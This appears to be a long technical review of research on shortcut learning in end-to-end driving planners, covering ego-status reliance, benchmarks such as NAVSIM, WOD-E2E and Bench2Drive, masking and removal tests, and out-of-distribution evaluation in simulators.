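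These properties of the test explain why ego status scores well, but planners with cameras came to depend on it more because of their design. UniAD and VAD first use an encoder called BEVFormer to convert the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid centered on the car in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one patch of ground. BEVFormer starts from a learned list of numbers for each cell and adds an encoding of the ego status before using any image information. This hardly affects perception, since BEVFormer's detection score is 51.7 with ego status and 51.5 without. But it cut UniAD's displacement error from 1.03 to 0.66 m and VAD's from 1.25 to 0.72 m. Researchers who left ego status out of the planning stage reported their planners as not using it, overlooking that it was already in the grid.

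When a planner receives ego status, training can use it to lower the error quickly, whereas using the images requires the network to learn to interpret them first. Li and colleagues observed this in their simple planner, BEV-Planner, which learns from recorded paths alone. With ego status, it converged very fast and reached an error of 0.35 m, the same as Ego-MLP, and its bird's-eye-view grid was most active around and behind the car. Without ego status, the grid was mostly active ahead of the car, where a driver would look.

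Training BEV-Planner, without ego status, to also draw a map of its surroundings raised its displacement error from 0.55 to 0.96 m, a worse result by the usual standard. But its curb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, and its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. The average hid the improvement on turns because the data contained so few of them.

### Blank images and false speeds

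Li and colleagues then corrupted the camera images of the trained VAD planner that received ego status in both places. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain raised its displacement error from 0.37 m to about 0.45 m. In rain, its detection score fell from 45.5 to 29.1 and its mapping score from 47.0 to 13.0, but its collision rate was slightly lower than with clean images. With entirely blank images, both perception scores were zero and the displacement error was 0.46 m.

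Blanking the images changed VAD's displacement error by only 9 cm, but it raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the curb collision rate from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was therefore getting some useful information from its cameras.

A version of VAD without ego status reacted very differently. Blank images raised its displacement error from 1.25 to 4.33 m and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. So the same design can learn to use its cameras when it has no easier source of information. Its curb collision rate didn't change, which is odd until one separates the commands. On turns the rate nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%. On straight roads, which dominate the average, it fell from 3.1% to 1.7% because the planner simply went straight on. (The paper's table has the two labels the other way round, but only this reading fits its text and its overall averages.)

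The team also gave the planner with ego status a false speed and left the images intact. Halving the speed or multiplying it by 1.5 gave an average error of 3.2 m, and setting it to zero gave 6.2 m. The error grew roughly in proportion to the change in speed, as it would if the planner multiplied speed by time. Li and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a safety risk. It is weaker evidence that the planner neglects the cameras than the blank-image test, because a car that really was going 1.5 times as fast ought to plan a longer path. A false speed of 100 m/s (360 km/h) gave stronger evidence than these smaller changes. The images were plainly inconsistent with that speed, but the planner still followed it, with an average error of 208 m.

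*PixelPilot* (2026) reports that two newer planners built on vision-language models, OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA, also had lower errors with ego status alone than with images alone. PixelPilot's own planner, which plans in the image and then converts the result to road positions, had a lower error with images alone (0.71 m) than with ego status alone (0.90 m).

### Filtering out the easy scenes

In response, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *NAVSIM*, from 120 hours of recorded driving. On the unfiltered data, a trivial planner that keeps its speed and direction scored 79% on their measure, against 91% for the human drivers. They then removed every scene in which the trivial planner scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%, since the scenes with low human scores probably had faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the trivial planner scored 22% and the human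 drivers 95%. The filtered set has about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing.

They also replaced the measure. A planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simulator drives the car along that path in a simplified view from above, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, called the PDM score, is

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12.

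Each part of the PDM score lies between 0 and 1, and a collision with a moving road user that is the car's fault makes the whole score zero. Human drivers scored 94.8% overall, with almost full marks for everything except progress (87.5%). The navigation command comes from the map, so it no longer reveals where the recorded driver ended up. In a comparison of about 150 planners in a separate simulator, the PDM score agreed better with closed-loop results than a displacement-based score did.

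The change restored a gap between planners with and without sensors. A small network that received only ego status scored 65.6, while four planners with cameras scored between 83.4 and 84.0. One of them, TransFuser, still reached 81.8 when trained without speed and acceleration, so its score did not come mainly from ego status. Dauner and colleagues acknowledged the remaining weaknesses: nothing in the simulation reacts to the car, errors can't build up over four seconds, and the score ignores traffic lights and stop signs. They recommended closed-loop simulators as a complement.

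For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult scenes, using automatic rules for situations such as roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. The rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The resulting benchmark has 4,021 segments showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving.

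Because several reactions to such a situation may be acceptable, trained raters scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A plan that stays within a set tolerance of one of these paths receives that path's rating. Beyond the tolerance, the score shrinks tenfold for each further tolerance-width of distance, but not below 4. At higher speeds, the sideways tolerance after three seconds is one metre, so a plan 1.2 m to the side of a path rated 10 would get about 6.3 at that point. Among 19 submissions, this score agreed only mildly with displacement error. WayNet, for example, had one of the smallest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most.

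WOD-E2E changes the scenes and the scoring, but the input is much the same as before. Planners get four seconds of the car's past positions, its velocity and acceleration, and a command that the team derived from the route the car drove over the following ten seconds. It is still an open-loop test, and Yang and colleagues advise treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators. Raters start the test at the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible, but their instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already started to act. If they followed that literally, the car's motion would sometimes reveal the right manoeuvre. The instruction's stated purpose is to avoid a bias from the motion history, so the wording may be a mistake.

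### Keeping ego status out of one branch

Other researchers changed the planner. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute planners' reliance on ego status to its early mixing into the bird's-eye-view grid, and think uneven data only worsens the problem. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, builds two grids from the same images. One branch does all the detection, mapping and prediction without receiving ego status. The other receives ego status and only plans. A final module weighs the two branches' proposed plans, starting from a summary of the grid built without ego status.

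On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had a displacement error of 0.47 m and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 m and 0.28% for its team's retrained VAD. The separation alone, which added only the second branch and the final module to the baseline, raised the displacement error from 0.57 to 0.62 m but lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. Without ego status, the grid blurs moving objects because the encoder can't correct for the car's own motion. Three further additions reduced the displacement error, and the largest drops came from starting the final module from the scene summary and from an extra mapping task.

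Li and colleagues' test with false speeds was repeated on three benchmarks to measure how much planners depend on ego status. Higher NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores are better.

| | VAD, true speed | VAD, speed set to zero | AdaptiveAD, true speed | AdaptiveAD, speed set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes displacement error | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 0.47 m | 4.08 m |
| NAVSIM score | 81.2 | 51.5 | 86.4 | 61.4 |
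| Bench2Drive driving score | 44.35 | 14.63 | 49.47 | 19.91 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD is markedly more resilient, and it beats VAD in every comparison with a false speed. But much of that lead already existed when the speed was correct. On nuScenes, the error grew roughly ninefold for both planners, and on Bench2Drive both lost just under 30 points. AdaptiveAD lost clearly less only on NAVSIM (25 points against 30). The strongest evidence for it is its error on nuScenes with an implausible reading of 100 m/s, which was 5.06 m against VAD's 14.93 m. The separate branch therefore limits the damage from an extreme reading but does not remove the dependence on the speed input.

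Traces of ego status could also leak back in during training, which sharpens the blurred grid by pushing it to resemble the grid that includes ego status. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the risk minimal because the process concentrates on the areas around other road users.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *ResAD*. Their planner first calculates where the car would go at constant velocity, and the network learns only the deviation from that path. Training can therefore concentrate on the reasons for departing from it, such as an obstacle or a red light. The researchers also vary the starting velocity at random during training so that the planner can tolerate sensor errors. ResAD scored 88.8 on NAVSIM, half a point above the best comparable planner in their table.

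### Driving from memory

NAVSIM's filter was meant to stop planners from succeeding on ego status alone. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) measures how much of the score a planner can still get without seeing the traffic. It modifies DrivoR, an existing planner that condenses its camera images into 64 lists of numbers, proposes 64 paths and picks the one it rates best. Instead of camera images of the current scene, the modified version, MemoryDrivoR, receives the ego status, the car's exact position and heading, and stored impressions of the same place from other drives.

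The team ran DrivoR's image encoder over the training recordings and stored its outputs with the camera's position and heading. The store for NAVSIM covers four cities and takes up 6.3 GB. In a test, the program looks up at most ten stored moments within 20 metres of the car, no more than one from each drive, and a small network compresses them for the planner. Most were recorded several weeks before or after the test scene, so they can't show which cars are there now or whether the light is red.

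The stored memories can show the road, and perhaps how busy the place usually is. To check this, the researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the road map and the road users from the memories. Compression barely affected the map (average precision fell from 49.7 to 49.1) but removed part of the already faint traces of old traffic (from 10.9 to 7.9). With an ordinary detailed map instead of the memories, the planner scored 86.6 on NAVSIM, so most of the benefit came from knowing the road layout. The memories added another 4.5 points.

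The following results all come from versions of DrivoR. "Ego status only" means the version uses neither cameras nor memories. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
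| RealEngine, closed-loop with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On the first version of NAVSIM, a planner that couldn't see the traffic beat most of the published camera-based planners in the comparison, including UniAD, which scored 83.4. With a single stored memory, a planner scored 89.8. Version 2 is a stricter test because other traffic reacts to the car and the planner has to plan again from artificial images of positions it could plausibly have reached. The planner lost only 1.7 points on version 2.

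Löwens and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short, four-second test and the ego status at its start. If the recorded driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the planner receives the deceleration, its memory contains a crosswalk ahead, and it only has to continue braking. NAVSIM's filter may contribute, since it keeps the scenes where driving at constant speed fails, and in many of those the manoeuvre is probably already under way. MemoryDrivoR also drove cautiously where dense traffic was likely. Its share of scenes without a collision was 98.3%, close to DrivoR's 99.0%, and its largest loss was on progress, where it scored 86.0 against DrivoR's 90.0.

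NAVSIM's defences worked against a planner with only ego status. Even DrivoR's more capable network scored about 21 points less without its cameras. The defences failed when a planner combined ego status with knowledge of the road. Such a planner can score 91.1 without seeing other road users, so reacting to them can add little to the score.

Planners without cameras did much worse on Bench2Drive. Every scenario begins with the car standing still, so the first ego status gives no useful information, and the routes are long enough for mistakes to accumulate. MemoryDrivoR finished only 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, and it hit more pedestrians and ran more red lights than DrivoR. It completed all five routes in which another car joins the motorway from a ramp, because slowing down before every ramp is enough there. Without cameras, the planners also tended to choose paths that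 kept the car still, much like the cars in the inertia problem. Making them pick the proposal with the most progress raised MemoryDrivoR's score from 26.6 to 34.7.

A long test isn't necessarily a demanding one. HUGSIM's episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, but its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, and MemoryDrivoR came within about four points of DrivoR. The gap was much larger in RealEngine's tests with inserted road users, where using the memories gave worse results than using none, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 21 such tests.

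A store of past drives is a deliberate form of memorisation. Ordinary planners might unintentionally memorise the test locations in their weights, because the training and test drives in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive cover many of the same places. Researchers have documented this in networks that draw road maps from camera images. To test for it, Löwens and colleagues trained the normal, camera-based DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. It scored 42.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, while the DrivoR trained on all cities scored 39.0. Leaving two towns out of the Bench2Drive training data made almost no difference (61.2 against 61.0). DrivoR evidently did not rely on memorising the places. But testing in an unfamiliar city wouldn't solve NAVSIM's problem, since a planner with cameras can detect the road layout there from its images and still ignore the traffic.

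The method needs accurate positions and repeated drives through the same places, though MemoryDrivoR still scored 86.9 on NAVSIM with position errors typical of consumer devices. WOD-E2E doesn't publish positions, so nobody has yet run this check on it.

### Is the planner at fault, or the test?

Unlike the dashboard brake light, ego status is information that a planner needs. Li and colleagues write that they do not oppose its use, only comparisons between planners that have it and planners that don't. Whether it helps depends a good deal on the training. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports closed-loop scores for planners in the nuPlan simulator with and without it:

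| Planner and training | Without ego status | With ego status |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network, reinforcement learning in closed loop | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The two planners that learned from recordings got worse when they received the car's state (ego status). The planner that learned by driving, and so experienced the consequences of its own actions, gained more than 11 points from the same input. This fits the evidence on causal confusion and suggests that removing ego status helps planners trained by imitation but would hurt a planner trained in closed loop.

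Nobody proposed road use for the planners that scored well without cameras, and Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an "impractical toy". Its score shows that a planner can pass the nuScenes test without perception, so passing doesn't show whether a camera-based planner perceives anything. DrivoR's lead over MemoryDrivoR is small on NAVSIM and large on Bench2Drive, so the small lead is due more to NAVSIM than to DrivoR. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that such models depended on their images to different degrees in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

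The trained VAD network produced nearly the same paths when its camera images were blanked, while a version that had never received ego status did not. A better test would have revealed this reliance on ego status but would not have removed it. The problem also occurs in difficult scenes. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) audited a finished planner in scenes with roadworks, dense crowds of pedestrians and vehicles behaving unusually, and found that removing the car's motion history changed its planned speed about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The images mattered considerably more for steering.

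## Removing inputs to find what a trained model relies on

Li and colleagues blanked all of VAD's camera images at once. Other researchers remove much less at a time, down to single pixels or single cars in a scene. Removing input can reveal shortcuts that test scores don't, but the results can be distorted because the altered input is unfamiliar to the model.

### Photographs with 95% of the pixels missing

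Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched one photograph at a time for the smallest part that keeps an image classifier confident. They call this part a sufficient input subset.

1. Run the network on the full image and note the class it predicts.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all images, and measure how far the confidence in that class falls.
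3. Keep the mask on the pixel that mattered least, and repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence passes a threshold such as 99%.

The restored pixels are the sufficient subset. Finding them by masking one pixel at a time would take about 4 billion runs of the network for a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, so for large images the researchers estimated every pixel's importance in a single calculation and masked 100 pixels at a time.

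They first used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird. On average, less than 5% of an image was enough for a network to classify it with 99% confidence. They then kept exactly 5% of every test image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and measured the accuracy of three networks trained on full images.

| Network | Full images | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 5% of pixels, chosen at random |
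|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images. Four people classified 100 images showing only the chosen pixels with 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 images and 10% for guessing. Colour probably helped them a little, since blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier uses parts of an image that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class.

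They found the same in Inception v3, a network trained on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. On average, the network needed 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels clustered near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in photographs of a traffic light and a street sign, they were in the sky.

MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* says the network classified traffic lights and street signs by backgrounds, edges and patterns of sky, regardless of what else was in the image. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a sufficient subset shows only that the sky was enough by itself. The network may also have used the traffic light when both were visible, and might have recognised the light with the sky masked. Inception v3 is a general photo classifier and not part of any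 car. MIT EECS suggests running the same search on a car's stop-sign recogniser. If the smallest sufficient subset were a tree branch, the car might stop where there is no sign.

Accuracy on held-out images could not reveal the fault, because those images come from the same collection as the training images. If people usually photograph traffic lights from below, sky predicts "traffic light" equally well in both. Carter and colleagues contrast this with overfitting, which does lower accuracy on held-out images. They cite a skin cancer classifier that did well on its benchmark by relying on rulers, which were in the pictures because dermatologists already suspected cancer. The size of the subsets was a warning sign, since they were smaller for images that the networks got wrong. Averaging several networks or hiding random pixels in training made the subsets larger, and the researchers regard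 both as partial remedies.

To show that the pixels carried real information about the classes, they trained new networks on the chosen 5% alone. These networks scored 92% to 95% on held-out images reduced in the same way. But the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the pattern of which pixels other selection methods had removed from CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with full images.

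Carter and colleagues' own results suggest a similar leak. A ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, higher than the 92.5% it reaches on full images and close to the ResNet18's 95.2%. The ResNet20 may have learned partly to infer the ResNet18's prediction from which pixels it chose. Randomly chosen pixels can't reveal a prediction, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels scored 50% to 54%. So scattered pixels do carry information about the class, but probably less than the higher scores suggest.

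### An audit based on physics

A person can see that sky is poor evidence for a traffic light, but a driving planner reacts to dozens of objects at once, and an automatic test needs a rule for which reactions make sense. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CADET: Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* that this rule can't come from the recordings.

Suppose a planner slows down near mailboxes because the recorded drivers often did. Removing the mailbox from the input can show that the planner relies on it, but not whether it is a shortcut or a real cause, since removing the car ahead changes the plan too. Comparing conditions can help, because a real cause should matter equally in sun, in rain and at night, while a coincidence may not. But if the drivers slowed near mailboxes in every condition, the mailbox would still look like a real cause.

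Their audit therefore adds a criterion from outside the data, which is whether the object could physically affect the car in the next few seconds. The relevance score is

detection confidence × the larger of (path overlap, urgency) × class weight.

Path overlap measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, extends into the car's path. Urgency rises as the time to a collision shrinks and is zero for an object that isn't on a collision course. The class weight is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The audit then removes each object in turn and measures how much the plan changes. An object's influence is this change divided by the largest change in the scene. The audit flags an object as a shortcut if influence × (1 − relevance) exceeds 0.5, but never if the relevance is 0.6 or more. It flags a mailbox with an influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, which scores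 0.79, but not a car ahead with an influence of 0.76 and a relevance of 0.78.

Nobody knows the true shortcuts of a real planner, so the team first compared four rules for finding shortcuts on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner programmed with two known shortcuts. This planner braked for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine.

| Rule for flagging an object | Flagged objects that were shortcuts | Shortcuts found |
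|---|---|---|
| High influence | 34% | 92% |
| Low physical relevance | 19% | 91% |
| Influence varies between conditions | 11% | 20% |
| High influence and low relevance | 95% | 89% |

The rule based on variation missed the mailboxes, as the argument implies. The combined rule also did best on three other versions of the programmed planner, though its results were less impressive on the one with the weakest shortcuts. However, these scenes suit the combined rule because the planted shortcuts were mostly stationary objects beside the road, which the relevance score is good at ruling out.

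The only real planner in the audit was SparseDrive, which represents each detected object as a list of numbers. The team tested it on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected objects, and removed an object by setting its numbers to zero. Removing a physically relevant object changed the planned path by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. SparseDrive thus relied about nine and a half times as much on physically relevant objects as on irrelevant ones.

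Guo and colleagues also picked out the most influential irrelevant object in each frame, and these objects changed the path by 0.048 on average. They conclude that in some frames the planner relies on an irrelevant object as much as on a relevant one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares the largest of many values in a frame with an average, and among dozens of irrelevant objects one will usually have an unusually large effect.

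Finally, Guo and colleagues removed the flagged objects and let SparseDrive plan again. Its displacement error rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and its stability score rose from 0.887 to 0.896. They take the nearly constant error as evidence that displacement error doesn't detect a planner's reliance on shortcuts, but the error would also have changed little if the flagged objects had mattered little. The stability score is weak evidence too, because on real frames it measures how little the plan changes when low-relevance objects are removed. In the artificial scenes, a rule that removed all such objects in advance scored a perfect 1.00, since nothing was left to remove. Guo and colleagues point this out and treat the real-frame score as an upper bound, leaving closed-loop tests to future work.

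### Relevant objects that the physics score rules out

The relevance score can also be wrong. In the artificial scenes, the audit occasionally flagged a slow, distant car that was about to cut in, because the car didn't yet count as a hazard.

Using detection confidence creates a more serious problem. Suppose that at night the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path with a confidence of 0.3. The relevance before the class weight is then about 0.3, well below the 0.6 that protects an object from being flagged. If the planner brakes mainly for this pedestrian, the influence is 1 and the product is 0.7, so the audit flags correct braking as a shortcut unless the class weight is large. The audit gives no score to a pedestrian the detector misses.

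Stationary objects outside the car's path score close to zero by design. These include a van parked at the kerb, even though a careful driver slows down because somebody may step out from behind it. An audit with this score can't distinguish such caution from needlessly braking at mailboxes.

These errors matter most if the audit runs while the car is driving. Guo and colleagues also propose this use, hiding the flagged objects from the planner, and state that the audit can't remove a true cause. That is true only when the relevance score is right. In the night example, the audit would hide the pedestrian from the planner.

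### Explanations that don't follow the cause

Some newer driving models put their reasoning into words before they choose an action. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee studied counterfactual reasoning, where the model asks and answers a what-if question, such as what would have happened if a pedestrian had not crossed against the signal. Developers have reported that such reasoning improves driving. Oh and Lee tested whether it makes the model attend to causes or works as a shortcut through language.

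One study trained two versions of each of five open vision-language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 6,661 clips filmed from vehicles, some showing accidents. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, decelerate or keep the current speed, but one also wrote a what-if question and its answer before choosing.

On 1,344 test clips, the what-if text made the models more cautious. Where stopping was correct, all five chose it more often, by 6 to 24 percentage points. Where keeping speed was correct, all five did worse, by up to 16 points. Overall accuracy, with each class weighted by its share of the test clips, rose in two models and fell in three, and it stayed between 42% and 53% throughout. A model that always kept its speed would have scored 50%. Training two of the models further with rewards did not remove the shift towards caution.

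The removal test used frames from just before a collision. Oh and Lee hid either the object that caused the accident, an unrelated object or a patch of background, and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. The models trained with what-if text did not distinguish between the three:

| Model | Cause hidden | Unrelated object hidden | Background hidden |
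|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 38.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

The versions without what-if text were no more selective. In two of the models, Oh and Lee also measured which parts of the image each generated word depended on. The what-if training hardly moved these areas closer to the object that caused the accident. They conclude that the text changes which actions the model prefers without making the choice depend on what is visible.

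They also tested whether danger words caused the caution by inserting text into clips of normal driving. With no inserted text, the Qwen model with what-if training wrongly chose to stop or decelerate in 69% of these clips, compared with 25% for the version without that training. The 69% rose to 72% with text about hazards and to 79% with harmless text, so danger words alone don't explain the caution.

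The tendency also appeared in ordinary driving, in an existing dataset with what-if questions. When the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without these questions also did so in 18.9% of cases, compared with 5.6% for the model trained with them. Most recorded driving is straight, so a model that seldom moves sideways can have a low average error, which may account for some of the reported gains.

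A larger AI model wrote the training descriptions and the decisions treated as correct. A human check of 100 clips found serious errors or invented objects in 14 of them, but four of the five models still shifted towards stopping on the 86 usable clips. Oh and Lee did not test specialised or closed driving models, so the result may not carry over to them. Masking a patch of background, which should seldom matter, changed between 36% and 52% of decisions, so the masks themselves may have disturbed the models.

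### Reliance or surprise

A model trained only on complete images may react to the mask used to hide part of an image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of a flatworm photograph and gave it to a ResNet-50 classifier. Whichever part they hid, the network misclassified the image, for example as a crossword puzzle or jigsaw puzzle, apparently because it treated the black squares as part of the picture. Across many photographs, masking shifted its answers towards mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. They call this distortion missingness bias.

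The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues used four rankings of which image areas mattered most to the ResNet, one of them random, and hid the top-ranked areas. The network changed its answers about equally often with all four. Oh and Lee's three masks also had similar effects. Their models may have ignored the cause of the accident, or the disturbance from masking any area may have obscured the difference. The comparison with people doesn't settle this, because people know that a masked area is only hidden.

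The bias can also push every prediction in the same direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant areas, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This change could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier had relied on the irrelevant areas.

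On CIFAR-10, networks trained on full images scored 10%, no better than guessing, when tested on a random 5% of pixels. Networks trained on such pixels scored 50% or more, so about 40 points of the drop came from the unfamiliar input and not from missing information. Networks that Carter and colleagues trained on the chosen 5% of pixels also did poorly on full images, scoring only 21% to 42%, although full images contain every pixel they had learned to use.

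An unfamiliar input would normally add to the change in a planner's output, so a small change is easier to interpret than a large one. VAD with ego status planned almost the same path from blank images, so it can't have relied on the images much for that path. The version without ego status had a much larger error, which combines the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input. A small change can still mislead if two inputs carry the same information, because the model can use either one when the other is gone. Guo and colleagues' method of setting an object's numbers to zero also gives SparseDrive an unfamiliar input, but it does so for every object, so the comparison between relevant and irrelevant objects is more reliable than the individual figures.

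Several methods try to make the altered input look more like real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on zeroed or blurred inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation" and recommends replacing the missing part with something that could occur in real data. This requires a second model to generate the replacement, and that model has to be checked too. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the simple fillings that remove information most effectively also push the image out of distribution fastest.

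Rong and colleagues filled each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to detect. They then ranked eight methods of finding important pixels, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when a fixed colour filled the gaps (a correlation of −0.01), but had a correlation of 0.61 with the new filling.

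Changing the network or its output can also help. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, so a tester can leave patches out instead of painting them black. The one that Jain and colleagues tested this way mostly gave the same answers even when large parts of the image were missing. Training with hidden patches made the ResNet much steadier, but the tester is then studying a different network. Sridhar and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a small correction to its outputs. On medical data, this often worked as well as retraining.

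Even realistic replacement can fail to remove a cue's effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired each image with a version that lacked one misleading cue, such as the water behind a bird. They ran both through the same classifier and, at one layer after another, replaced the original image's values at the cue's position with those from the version without the cue. In early layers this undid the cue's effect on the answer. In later layers it often didn't, because the cue's influence had already spread to other parts of the network.

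This matters for the audit of SparseDrive, where the team deleted objects only after the planner had processed the images and detected the objects. If the numbers representing neighbouring objects already contained information about a deleted object, the audit would understate how much the planner relied on that object.

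## Driving policies tested in seasons, scenes and lighting they were not trained on

Masking part of an image can give a model input that no camera would produce. Testers can instead leave the input whole and change the conditions, such as the season or the time of day, but they then need to know which conditions the policy was trained on. Researchers do most of this work in simulators, where they can repeat the same drive for every policy without endangering anyone.

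### New towns and new weather

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the driving simulator *CARLA* and used it to test policies in conditions they were not trained on. They built two towns and trained the policies only in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of roads, in four kinds of weather. They then tested the policies in both towns and in two kinds of weather not used in training. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h, even if it hit something on the way.

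On the hardest task, with other cars and pedestrians, a policy trained by imitation succeeded in 83% of drives in the training conditions and 82% in new weather, but only 38% in the new town. A conventional system of separate modules also did worst in the new town, succeeding in 77%, 89% and 24% of drives respectively. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the poor results in the new town to the training data, which contained several kinds of weather but only one town, with its own buildings and textures.

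The scores rose quickly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists a policy from 2019 that succeeded in 99% or 100% of drives in Town 2, with and without traffic and in both old and new weather. By then Codevilla and colleagues had built NoCrash, a stricter test in the same two towns, which they used to get their results on cars that stop and never restart. It has three levels of traffic, and any collision above a set force ends the drive as a failure. In the new town and weather, their best policy succeeded in 90% of drives with traffic on the original test, but on NoCrash it succeeded in little more than half of drives in moderate traffic and about a quarter in dense traffic. Even in the training town and weather, its success rate on NoCrash was 97% on empty roads and 42% in dense traffic.

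They also trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. The success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42% between runs, or 38% if the network had first been trained to classify ordinary photographs. A gap of a few points between two policies, each trained once, may therefore be due to chance.

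### Benchmarks that reuse the training scenarios

Jia, Yang and colleagues designed *Bench2Drive* (2024) because researchers were still judging most end-to-end systems by open-loop error. Each of its 220 routes is about 150 m long and contains one difficult situation, such as merging or emergency braking. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the official training set has 2 million frames from 12 towns, 23 kinds of weather and 44 kinds of situation.

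That variety makes Bench2Drive a broad test of driving, but not an OOD test. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls it a "training" benchmark because the policies have already driven in the test towns. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) makes the same criticism of CARLA benchmarks generally. It uses 100 pairs of routes to measure the drop in performance that reusing training conditions hides. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other has the same road and traffic but one targeted change, so the difference in score is due to that change.

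The success rate of seven learned policies was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. When a wall printed with a photograph of a road blocked the way, the scores of the four strongest policies fell from nearly perfect to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, has lidar, which detects the wall whatever is printed on it. Another, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it can't misperceive anything. Its score for driving around roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones at the side were removed, although the large warning sign was still in its lane. It had been using the cones as a shortcut for deciding when to change lanes. The policies' scores fell by only 7.2% when they had to brake for unfamiliar things, such as animals in place of pedestrians.

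A closed-loop score can also depend on the software around the policy. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route. On ten Bench2Drive routes, it scored 48.57, while UniAD scored 53.42 and VAD 52.37. Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a policy's own steering with steering towards the next route point. With this switched off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and VAD's barely changed, at 52.49.

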